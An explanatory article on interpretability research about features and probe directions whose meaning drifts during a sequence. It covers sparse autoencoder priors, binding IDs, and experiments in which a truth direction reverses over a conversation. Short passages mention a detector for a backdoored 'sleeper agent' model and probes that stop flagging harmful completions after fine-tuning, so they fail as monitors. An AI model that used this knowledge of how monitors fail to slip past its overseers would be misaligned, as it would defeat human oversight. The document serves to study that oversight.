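# Features whose meaning changes in the course of a sequence or episode

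## What is a feature, and when has its meaning changed?

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a feature is a pattern of internal activity to which people have assigned a meaning, such as that a passage is in French or that a statement is false. Researchers look for features to read what a network is computing, and sometimes to change it. They usually settle a feature's meaning once, from a collection of examples, and then assume it applies at every point of whatever the network processes next, which may be a conversation, a video or several hours of work by an AI agent. This is sound only if the meaning stays the same throughout the sequence, which it does not always do. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true answers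 from false ones can reverse during a single conversation.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which every layer reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and one layer changes it like this:

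new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel that, at any layer, equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

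The weights are the numbers that determine what attention and the MLPs compute. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs, so the model processes its ten-thousandth token with the same weights as its first. The activations are the vectors themselves, and they depend on the earlier text through attention. The word "yes" can therefore produce quite different vectors in the stream near the start and end of a conversation. This is how a feature's meaning could change while the network stays the same.

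Researchers first looked for meanings in single neurons. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores far more concepts than its vectors have entries, and does so by giving each concept a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with other directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the vector, so it need not correspond to any single neuron. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Their counterexamples include concepts that seem to lie along curved surfaces.

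### Finding, labelling and steering

If researchers know which concept they want, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from an activation vector x. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where w is a direction of the same length as x and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and a high score counts as "yes". To find w and b, researchers record the activations for examples that people have labelled, such as true and false answers, and fit the two quantities so that the scores separate the groups. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other. In both cases the result is a concept direction, and its label comes from the contrast that people built into the examples.

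The contrast used to find a direction can be very different from the direction's eventual use. According to the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. They recorded the model's activations on the question of whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and used the difference as their direction. This direction almost perfectly separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. Their explanation is that the two kinds of input lie so far apart that many directions separate them, so the success does not establish that this direction means danger.

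A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector into a much longer list f of feature values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps the values from going below zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most entries of f at zero, often by adding a penalty on their total size. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary feature. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with a dictionary of 12,288 features for vectors of 1,536 numbers, and the encoder keeps the 32 largest features for each vector. After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what those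 inputs have in common.

Probing measures a model's activations, whereas steering changes them. During a run, researchers add a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations x, which become x + αv. If v is the difference between average activations on requests that the model refuses and on requests that it fulfils, adding v should make refusals more frequent. The effect depends heavily on α. When Du and colleagues steered a small model on mathematics problems with features that reinforcement learning had amplified, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 0.050 to 0.192 at α = 10 but fell to zero at α = 20. Comparisons of steering at two points in a sequence therefore have to use the same strength at both.

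### Three tests of meaning

Researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), mechanistic interpretability researchers typically count any meaningful information they can extract from activations. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the activation must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. To determine whether a feature's meaning has changed over time, it helps to identify the separate claims implied by its label and test each one.

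In the firing test, researchers look at which inputs make the feature active. A feature labelled "coffee" should fire on mentions of coffee and stay near zero elsewhere. In the indication test, they count how often the concept is present when the feature fires. In the steering test, they add the feature's direction to the model's activations and see whether the output moves towards the concept.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a probe may read information that is left over from earlier processing and that later layers never use. It then passes the indication test, but steering does nothing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for regret and mourning that fires on the right words and also pushes the output towards sadness. It also describes many features that don't match their labels in either firing or steering. Hoang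 and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's scores for the next token. Features with clear descriptions sometimes had weak or unexpected effects, and steering could even work against the intended direction. Because effects vary this much between prompts, a difference between two positions in one text is weak evidence that a feature's meaning has changed until someone has measured the ordinary variation.

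Write z_t for the feature's value at position t, and C_t for the presence of the concept there. Meaning drift is then a change with t, at fixed weights, in

P(C_t | z_t = z)

which is the probability of the concept given the feature's value, or else in the effect of adding αv at position t. Position is mostly a stand-in for the text that has accumulated by then. For a dictionary feature, only values above zero matter, because its label interprets activity and not silence. For a probe there is a borderline case. If all its scores slide down by the same amount, the probability at any given score changes, yet the true and false cases are as far apart as before and a new cut-off repairs the reading. It is more sensible to count that as a change of strength. The probability also moves when the concept simply becomes rarer or more common, a base-rate effect that any serious test has to remove.

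A feature can keep the same firing pattern but no longer mean what it did. In an invented example, a company has a model process payment requests in one long session. A dictionary feature fires whenever a request contains the word "approved", and its label is "the manager has authorised this payment". Halfway through, the user announces that "approved" will now mark requests that still await the manager, and "closed" will mark requests she has signed. The clerks make a few mistakes both before and after the change.

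| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests the manager has authorised | 50 | 50 |
| Requests on which the feature fires | 50 | 50 |
| Authorised requests among those | 45 | 5 |
| P(authorised given firing) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The feature passes the firing test in both halves, since it is active only on "approved", but it fails the indication test in the second half. Half of the requests are authorised throughout, so a change in base rates cannot explain the failure. A monitor that released money whenever the feature fired would be right nine times in ten before the announcement and one time in ten after it. Adding the feature's direction might make the model release payments early in the session and hold them back later, in which case the feature's effect would also have drifted. Or it might only make the model write "approved", both early and late in the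 session.

Whether a feature's meaning has drifted always depends on its label. One could fairly say that this feature always meant the word "approved", not authorisation, and that only the use of the word changed. Under that narrower label, what the feature indicates has not drifted. But the label is of little use to someone guarding the payments, who could have searched the text for the word. People read features because they want the wider concept, so the wider label is the one that must pass the tests.

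### Changes that look similar

Activation drift is a change in how strongly a feature is active while its meaning stays the same. Du and colleagues found a probable case in a small set of features that matters for arithmetic. Removing these features from the model after reinforcement learning cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Before that training, the features' activity faded as the model wrote out its answer, but after it the activity persisted. This result is about how strongly the features are active, and it doesn't show whether they indicate anything different late in an answer. The term "drift" can mislead in this literature, because Du and colleagues define it as a change in a feature's average activation between two stages of training, which need not involve a change in meaning.

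In a handoff, one feature represents a concept at first and another represents it later. The payment session contains a handoff if the dictionary also has a feature for "closed", because that feature indicates authorisation after the announcement. A handoff can also happen without drift. The old feature then rarely fires, but it is still right when it does. An observer who watches only the old feature will miss cases of the concept, whereas a feature whose meaning has drifted produces false readings.

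Ordinary polysemanticity does not depend on position in a sequence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe polysemantic neurons as active in contexts so diverse that no single explanation covers them. A feature that fires equally often on river banks and savings banks, both at the start of a text and at the end, fits that description, but its meaning has not drifted. Polysemanticity and drift are easy to confuse if one ignores position. Over the whole session, the payment feature fires 100 times, 50 of them correctly, so it would look like a feature with two meanings or a badly chosen label. Only splitting the session into halves shows that the feature was a good indicator in the first half and a misleading one in the second.

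Further training can also change what a feature means, but it does so by changing the weights. Du and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from all stages of a reinforcement learning run, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout, and then compared which features were active. The overlap with the original model (features active in both, divided by features active in either) fell from 1.0 to 0.716 over 600 training steps. Probes can fail faster. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fitted to a model still in training decayed to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The information was intact, and a linear map with an added constant, fitted between old and new activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a real case of sliding scores: during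 fine-tuning, a frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless completions until it no longer flagged the harmful ones, although the two groups remained separable. A team knows when it has updated a model and can refit its probes afterwards, but no such update marks a change in meaning within a run, where the weights are fixed.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift, a term from neuroscience, as a gradual change in how individual neurons encode the same input, without a return to their earlier state, while behaviour stays the same. The paper attributes this to changes such as those in the synapses, the brain's counterpart of weights. Meaning drift, by contrast, happens while the weights are fixed, can reverse within one conversation and may accompany a change in what the model does.

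## Why do standard dictionaries assume that meaning stays fixed?

A standard sparse autoencoder handles each position of a text separately, so shuffling all the activation vectors from a novel wouldn't change the autoencoder's total loss on them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training implicitly assumes that concepts at different positions are independent of one another, and measures how badly the assumption fits two language models. Standard dictionaries also assume that each feature means the same thing throughout a text. That assumption comes from using one decoder direction and one label per feature at every position, and doesn't follow from independence.

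### The training loss as a probability

For a text of T tokens, the loss (without the constant b_dec) is

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − W_dec f_t‖² + λ Σ_t R(f_t)

where x_t is the activation vector at position t, f_t is its code (the list of feature values), R is the sparsity penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. The first sum is the reconstruction error and the second is the cost of active features.

Lubana and colleagues read training as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which means choosing the codes that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

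P(codes | activations) ∝ P(activations | codes) · P(codes)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the codes before anyone has seen the activations. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable codes are those that minimise

−log P(activations | codes) − log P(codes)

This has the same form as the loss. If the reconstruction errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, the first term is the squared error, apart from scaling and a constant. The second term must then be the sparsity penalty, and solving for the prior gives

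P(f_1, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σ_t R(f_t)) = Π_t exp(−λ R(f_t))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability of the whole sequence splits into one factor per position, which makes the codes at different positions independent. Because R is the same function at every position, the codes are also identically distributed, and therefore stationary. Under this prior, a feature for French that is active at token 50 is no more likely than usual to be active at token 51.

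The derivation covers the common types of SAE, although they limit activity differently. The original ReLU version penalises the sum of the feature values, and JumpReLU penalises the number of active features. TopK allows exactly K active features at each position, a constraint that can also be written as a sum over positions. BatchTopK fits the derivation less well, since it fixes only the average number of active features across a batch. If that total is strictly fixed, positions become slightly dependent, because extra active features at one leave fewer for the others. Lubana and colleagues get independence by treating the constraint as a penalty.

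A prior that conflicts with the data can still produce good codes. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) argued this in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, during a dispute among cosmologists about how to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background. Critics said one method's sparsity penalty assumed the wrong distribution for the signal. Starck and colleagues replied that MAP solutions generally don't follow the prior, and that the same penalty can recover some signals exactly even though the matching prior describes them badly. Something similar could be true of SAEs. The encoder computes f_t from x_t, and attention has already brought earlier text into x_t, so neighbouring codes can be strongly correlated regardless of the prior. Experiments would have to show whether the mismatch does any harm.

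### A constant budget of features

The number of active features at position t, written ‖f_t‖₀, depends only on f_t. It follows as a corollary that these counts are independent and identically distributed too:

P(‖f_1‖₀, …, ‖f_T‖₀) = Π_t P(‖f_t‖₀)

Under the prior, the expected number of active features is therefore the same at the ten-thousandth token as at the tenth, even though the model may have much more information to represent by then.

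Lubana and colleagues also consider activations that vary in m independent directions around some point, when the SAE can use only K features at a time, with K smaller than m. They prove that an SAE with low error must then use different sets of features for different points in the region, which they call support switching. If the same K features were active throughout the region, every reconstruction would lie in a flat K-dimensional slice, because the decoder only adds up multiples of K fixed directions. Such a slice cannot cover an m-dimensional region, so the error would be high. The main text states the result for K ≤ m, but the proof needs K < m, since m features can cover a flat m-dimensional region without switching. The result also doesn't establish how close together the points with different features are.

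For example, suppose that activations are two-dimensional and can point anywhere between 0° and 90°. The dictionary has features at 10°, 30°, 50° and 70°, and only one can be active at a time. An activation at 19° is closest to the first feature, and one at 21° is closest to the second, so two almost identical activations have no active feature in common. If a story gradually moves the activation from 19° to 21°, there is a handoff, in which the first feature turns off and the second turns on. Neither feature's meaning has drifted, because each still stands for the same range of angles.

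The penalty can also make a feature flicker. Take one feature with a direction of length 1, and let c be the part of the activation along that direction that other features don't explain. The best value f for the feature minimises (c − f)² + λf, which gives

f = c − λ/2 if c is above λ/2, and f = 0 otherwise

With λ = 1, the feature is active at c = 0.6 and silent at c = 0.4. A property of a whole passage, such as its language or topic, may hover around that threshold from word to word, so the feature switches on and off while the property stays the same. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes this pattern as common, with conceptual features firing at scattered positions across a context. The concept may well still be present when such a feature is silent, but this doesn't affect what the feature means when it fires.

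### Measurements on two language models

Lubana and colleagues compared the prior with activations from two openly available language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on samples from the Pile, a large text collection. For two of their three measurements, they also built a stationary surrogate, a version of the data altered to remove any trend over positions.

The first measurement estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy at a given position. They took the activations at position t from many texts, scaled each to length 1, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The estimate is

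effective dimension at t = 1 / (average squared similarity)

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, two activations share a direction with probability 1/k, so the formula gives k. In both models this number rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in the surrogate, which was made by shuffling the positions within each text.

They conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them. This goes further than the measurement, which compares different texts. If the texts were spread evenly over 100 unrelated topics, with a single topic feature active in each, the effective dimension would be 100, but an SAE would need only one feature per activation. Texts that begin alike and then diverge could produce the same rise.

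Reconstruction errors are more direct evidence for a growing number of concepts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggested that the residual stream holds more features there. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, the error for the residual stream rises quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually levels off. For MLP layers, the error instead peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

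Assuming that meaning stays fixed seems to do little practical harm, at least over a few thousand tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. These SAEs can evidently use more features than usual when an activation requires it. A shorter version of the study by Lubana and colleagues, also titled *Priors in Time*, reports that SAEs get worse over time at both recovering concepts and reconstructing activations.

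The second measurement is autocorrelation, the similarity between an activation and an earlier one, which Lubana and colleagues measured at gaps of 5 to 20 tokens. In a stationary sequence, this similarity depends only on the size of the gap, but in both models it also depended on the position. Their surrogate replaces the similarities at each gap with their average, so it can't vary with position. It shows what stationarity would look like, but not how much variation to expect from chance.

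The third measurement was how much of an activation can be rebuilt from earlier ones. They found the combination of the preceding tokens' activations that came closest to the current activation. With 500 preceding tokens, such combinations accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Some of this comes from having so many vectors to combine, but activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture only about 22% on average.

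The method chooses the best combination after seeing the activation itself, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much of an activation is predictable in advance. When Lubana and colleagues trained an attention module to rebuild Gemma's activations from earlier ones, it explained between 29% and 40% of the variance, depending on the type of text.

The activations are clearly neither independent nor stationary, and standard SAEs appear to lose some of this structure. Lubana and colleagues split activations from stories into a slowly changing part and a fast-changing part. The codes of standard SAEs had a similarity of 0.54 to the fast part but only 0.35 to 0.37 to the slow part, on a scale from 0 to 1. This means they capture slow information poorly, which is a different problem from a feature changing its meaning.

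### One vector in two contexts

An informal argument from 2024 holds that the activation at a single position can be ambiguous until the last attention layer, so the same vector may mean different things in two texts. A later attention layer can resolve the ambiguity using the rest of the text. The model must be able to read other positions, because otherwise it would have to predict each word from the previous word alone. This weakens the case for studying single positions in isolation.

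For example, suppose two stories each mention two cups and end with a question about the cup that came first. The model stores an address with each drink, (1, 0) for the first cup and (0, 1) for the second. At the question, it forms the vector (5, 0), which stands for "whatever is in the first cup".

| | First cup | Second cup | Vector at the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | coffee | tea | (5, 0) | coffee |
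| Story B | beer | wine | (5, 0) | beer |

Attention multiplies the vector at the question with each address, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The first cup scores 5 and the second scores 0. It then converts the scores into weights, and the first cup receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 0.993

The model therefore retrieves coffee in story A and beer in story B, even though its weights and the vector at the question are the same in both. Someone who had seen only stories like A might label the direction "coffee", which would be wrong in story B. The label "first cup" would be right in both, but a reader would have to look up the cup's contents in the text.

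Language models do use vectors of this kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts about where people live, such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a binding ID, a vector that marks which items belong together, to the activations of both the person and the country. When they swapped the two countries' IDs in LLaMA-30B, the model paired Alice with Thailand, and accuracy on questions about where each person lives fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03. Swapping the people's IDs as well restored the correct pairs and brought accuracy back to at least 0.97. Random vectors had almost no effect. The IDs also worked when Feng and Steinhardt moved them from one task to another, so they aren't tied to particular people or countries.

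In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very close to the example of the two cups. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about one of them. In one pair of stories, the answer was "coffee" for the first and "tea" for the second. When they copied the vector at the final token of the second story into the same place in the first, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the first story. The vector evidently referred to a position in the order of the drinks, and the model looked up that position in the story it was processing. After layer 56, the same operation produced "tea", because the lookup had already happened and the vector now carried the drink itself. Both effects were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

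*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also treats binding IDs as directions and describes a group of attention heads that redirects retrieval from one item to another. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that such IDs may be a challenge for any analysis that relies only on feature vectors.

In a real model, the vectors at the two questions would almost certainly differ at least slightly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts to a standard transformer almost certainly produce different vectors at their last token, and reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. The whole vector would therefore, in principle, identify the story. But a feature is only one component of the vector, and two different vectors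 can have exactly the same component along one direction, so the ambiguity remains for anyone who reads features one at a time.

The argument compares two separate texts, but it also applies to a single long one. At token 100 the model can attend only to the first 100 tokens, while at token 10,000 it can also attend to everything since. If the characters refill their cups with different drinks in between, a vector for "first cup" leads to one drink early on and another later. This shows that a feature's wider meaning can change within a text, but not how often it does.

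### Dependence without a change of meaning

The measurements of Lubana and colleagues are compatible with features whose meanings never change. For example, a feature can mean French throughout a document even though its values are neither independent across positions nor stationary. Once a document has switched to French, the feature tends to stay active, so its values at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated. If the documents in a collection tend to switch to French halfway through, the feature's average activity also rises with position.

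Lubana and colleagues assume fixed directions when they justify their measure of dimension. They model each activation as x_t = V a_t, where the dictionary V is the same at every position and only the distribution of the coefficients a_t changes, so all the non-stationarity comes from how often and how strongly the concepts are active. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found this kind of dependence in standard SAEs, where later activations stay aligned with a feature's unchanged decoder direction for some time after it fires. They also point out that a correlation between whole activations doesn't reveal which features produce it.

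Meaning can also change without affecting these statistics. In the payment example from the previous section, the feature for "approved" fires on half of the requests both before and after the user redefines the word. If the requests arrive in random order, the feature fires independently from one request to the next and at a constant rate, as the SAE's prior assumes. Yet after the redefinition, it no longer reliably indicates the manager's authorisation.

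The prior on the codes doesn't determine what the features mean. The prior is P(f_1, …, f_T), which involves only the codes. A feature's meaning is P(C_t | z_t = z), which also involves the concept C_t. Because the loss doesn't contain C_t, it can't imply any assumption about what the features mean.

The assumption of fixed meaning comes from the decoder and the labelling, neither of which depends on the independence prior. The decoder matrix W_dec has no index t, so each feature has the same direction at every position. The labelling gives each feature a single description for all texts and positions. Adding a penalty on the difference between f_t and f_{t−1} would make neighbouring codes dependent, but every feature would keep its one direction and one label. Giving each position its own decoder while keeping the original penalty would let a feature's direction change, but the prior would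 still treat the codes as independent. Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose as a remedy, models dependence on earlier text but uses the same dictionary at every position.

The single label is more likely to fail than the fixed direction. A direction may still describe the activations accurately after its label has become wrong, as in the payment example. A low reconstruction error late in a text, such as *Llama Scope* reports at 8,192 tokens, is therefore good evidence that the directions still fit the activations, but no evidence that the labels are still correct. Checking the labels requires knowing independently whether the concept is present at each point.

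## Can a concept direction reverse during a conversation?

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a direction for factual truth by asking a model yes/no questions with known answers before and after a conversation. They then compared how true and false answers scored along that direction. On basic science questions, true answers scored higher throughout. On questions about the conversation's own topic, true answers scored higher at the start, but false answers scored higher at the end.

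### Measuring the gap between true and false answers

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, an openly available chat model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. This made "Yes" the right answer about as often as "No". Otherwise, a probe could do well just by telling the two words apart.

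Generic questions cover basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Topic questions are about the subject of a particular conversation. For a conversation about consciousness, one is whether the model has qualia (subjective experiences). Only the generic questions were used to find the direction.

For each question, Lampinen and colleagues inserted "Yes" and "No" separately as the model's reply and recorded the residual stream at that token. This shows how the model represents an answer even if it would never give it. They then used logistic regression to fit a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. The probe is fitted to give a score that, converted into a probability, is high for true answers and low for false ones.

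Write φ(q, a) for the score when answer a follows question q, and let a⁺ be the true answer and a⁻ the false one. The margin adds up the gaps between them:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that false answers do. Here is an invented example with two questions:

| Question | Answer | Score at the start | Score at the end |
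|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | No (true) | 3 | −2 |
| | Yes (false) | −2 | 1 |
| Do you run on computer hardware? | Yes (true) | 2 | −3 |
| | No (false) | −1 | −1 |

At the start, the margin is (3 + 2) + (2 + 1) = 8. At the end, it is (−2 − 1) + (−3 + 1) = −5, so the direction now ranks the answers in the wrong order.

Two of the confusions described earlier, a uniform shift in scores and a change in base rates, cannot make the margin negative. If every score had fallen by 4, both gaps would be as wide as before and the margin would still be 8. The base rate is fixed because every question appears once with its true answer and once with its false one, so exactly half of the pairs are true at any point in the conversation. But the margin is a sum, so a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones, and a negative value doesn't mean that every question has reversed.

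### Opposite day

The first test was a short script based on opposite day, a children's game in which people say the opposite of what they mean. The user announces that today is opposite day and asks for opposite answers. In keeping with the game, the scripted reply is that today is not opposite day and the answers will not be opposites. In the next two exchanges, the scripted answers are that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun, both of which are false.

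Before the script, the direction cleanly separated true from false answers to the held-out science questions. The margin between them shrank a great deal after the announcement and was negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, found in the same way using yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. The model's answers changed along with the scores. Its accuracy on general facts was 99.0% without the script and 11.8% with it.

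This doesn't yet show that a direction for truth has changed its meaning, because the direction may always have stood for the answer that the model is supposed to give. That answer is usually the true one, since training encourages truthful answers, but the two differ on opposite day. The narrower label would then have been correct all along, as with the feature for "approved" in the payment example.

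Lampinen and colleagues therefore looked for a more robust direction by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data. A direction for "the expected answer" can't separate true from false answers in the combined data, because it gives high scores to true answers in the ordinary examples and to false answers in the opposite-day ones. The regression has to find a direction that correlates with truth in both settings. They used that direction for the rest of their experiments on reading truth from activations.

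### What happened in conversations

The sturdier direction still reversed in longer conversations. One of these, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Chakras are a clearer test because whether a language model is conscious is more open to dispute.

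Gemma had not taken part in either conversation. The researchers replayed the scripts as though it had written the model's side, and tested the questions at successive points. In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant, while the margin for topic questions went from positive to negative. They then held the consciousness conversation with Gemma, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed, and found a similar reversal. The model evidently doesn't have to produce the text itself for its representations to change.

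The accuracy of the model's own answers fell along with the topic margins:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

The 0% is more informative than a score near 50% would have been. A model that had lost track of the facts would get about half the questions right by guessing, and so would one that said yes to everything, because the questions are balanced. To get all of them wrong, the model must still distinguish the answers in some way. The result for consciousness, 36.4%, is not very far from guessing. Generic knowledge was not all equally stable, and the model's answers about its own identity became much worse after a conversation in which it had claimed to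 be a god.

Further experiments help narrow down the cause. In one, Gemma replayed both sides of a scripted argument between two language models about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A single message can therefore undo the change, which doesn't build up steadily as the text gets longer.

False statements in the context are not enough to cause a reversal either. In another experiment, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model replied with one. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test, but much less than in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the role that the conversations give the model.

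They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the scripted model criticised its earlier answers. The margin for chakras questions moved much of the way back towards the correct order but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. This looks more like a change in strength than in meaning, since the true answers still scored higher.

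### Layers, model sizes and another way to find the direction

The reversal doesn't depend on one layer. Truth became reliably readable around layers 24 to 26, about a third of the way through the model, and the results were fairly similar in every layer after that, especially for the chakras conversation.

Some of the stability of generic facts in the main results comes from how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the direction best classified held-out generic questions, and they included the conversations themselves in that comparison. This doesn't explain the reversal on topic questions, because they used only generic questions to choose the layer.

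Larger models changed more. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4B model showed little reliable change. Size itself could explain this, or the smallest model may just be worse at using a long context. Three sizes from one family aren't enough to tell which.

The results replicated only partially in Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba. Its directions for factuality and ethics reversed on opposite day, though the results were noisier than Gemma's. But with no prior conversation, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, about as good as guessing. This left no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal, so the evidence from realistic conversations comes from Gemma alone.

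Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, Burns and colleagues' 2022 method for finding a truth direction without labels. Because "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct, the method looks for a direction along which the two answers to a question get consistently opposed scores. The researchers ran the search 100 times and kept the 70 directions that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions when no conversation came before them. On topic questions, these directions usually did better than chance before a conversation, but often scored at or below chance after it. Many also failed on generic questions after a conversation, so they were less dependable than the supervised direction.

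### How far the evidence goes

In the conversations tested, the reversal fits the definition of meaning drift. The weights are fixed, half of the answers are true at every point, and a high score goes from indicating a true answer to indicating a false one. But the change is specific to a subject. At the same point in the chakras conversation, a high score still indicates a true answer to a question about sound in a vacuum. Checking the direction on general knowledge late in a conversation would therefore not have revealed the reversal.

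How often this happens is unknown. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, so Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations, and they chose ones that push a model towards unusual claims. They studied few concepts, and tested ethics only in opposite-day conversations. They took their readings after the answer was in the text, which makes it hard to determine whether the direction helps produce answers. Asking the question may also change the model's state, for example by prompting it to take on a different role. They did not establish the mechanism behind the reversals.

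Results on ordinary quiz questions are less dramatic. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to the activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B during its first answer to trivia questions, to predict whether the answer was correct. Tran then froze the probe and varied the user's reply. In one version, the user disputed the answer and suggested a plausible but wrong alternative.

Tran measured the probe with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. After this single message, AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a uniform shift in the scores can't explain the drop. Part of the drop may come from a change in the wrong answers, some of which the user had now supplied. The probe still did better than chance, so its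 ability to separate correct from wrong answers weakened but did not reverse.

The user's message barely changed how well the model could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When Tran asked it whether its own answer was true and scored the answer by the probability it gave to "true", AUROC was 0.852 before the message and 0.862 after it. He concludes that the frozen probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is correct. When the user only asked again and the model repeated a mistake, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer the user had supplied.

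This pattern didn't generalise well. On held-out questions, scores for repeated mistakes rose less in Llama-3-8B, by 0.20. In Qwen2-7B the rise was too small to distinguish from zero, in Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the scores fell, and in Qwen2.5-14B they rose or fell depending on whether the user asked again or agreed. The analysis was also exploratory. Tran had registered two hypotheses in advance, neither of which met its criterion, and he noticed the link with repeated answers afterwards. His results make it more plausible that probes for correctness can go wrong in everyday exchanges, but don't show that this generally happens.

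### Steering before and after a conversation

A direction's meaning also includes what it causes, and Lampinen and colleagues' results on this are mixed. They couldn't change an answer by steering with the direction from their main experiments, because they had measured it at a token where the answer was already given. So they fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, again using generic questions with and without the opposite-day script. This direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes", so adding it to the activations should make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question.

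With no conversation, adding the concept direction made the model more inclined to answer yes. After the full chakras conversation, adding it made the model more inclined to answer no to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, its effect on questions about consciousness was much the same as before.

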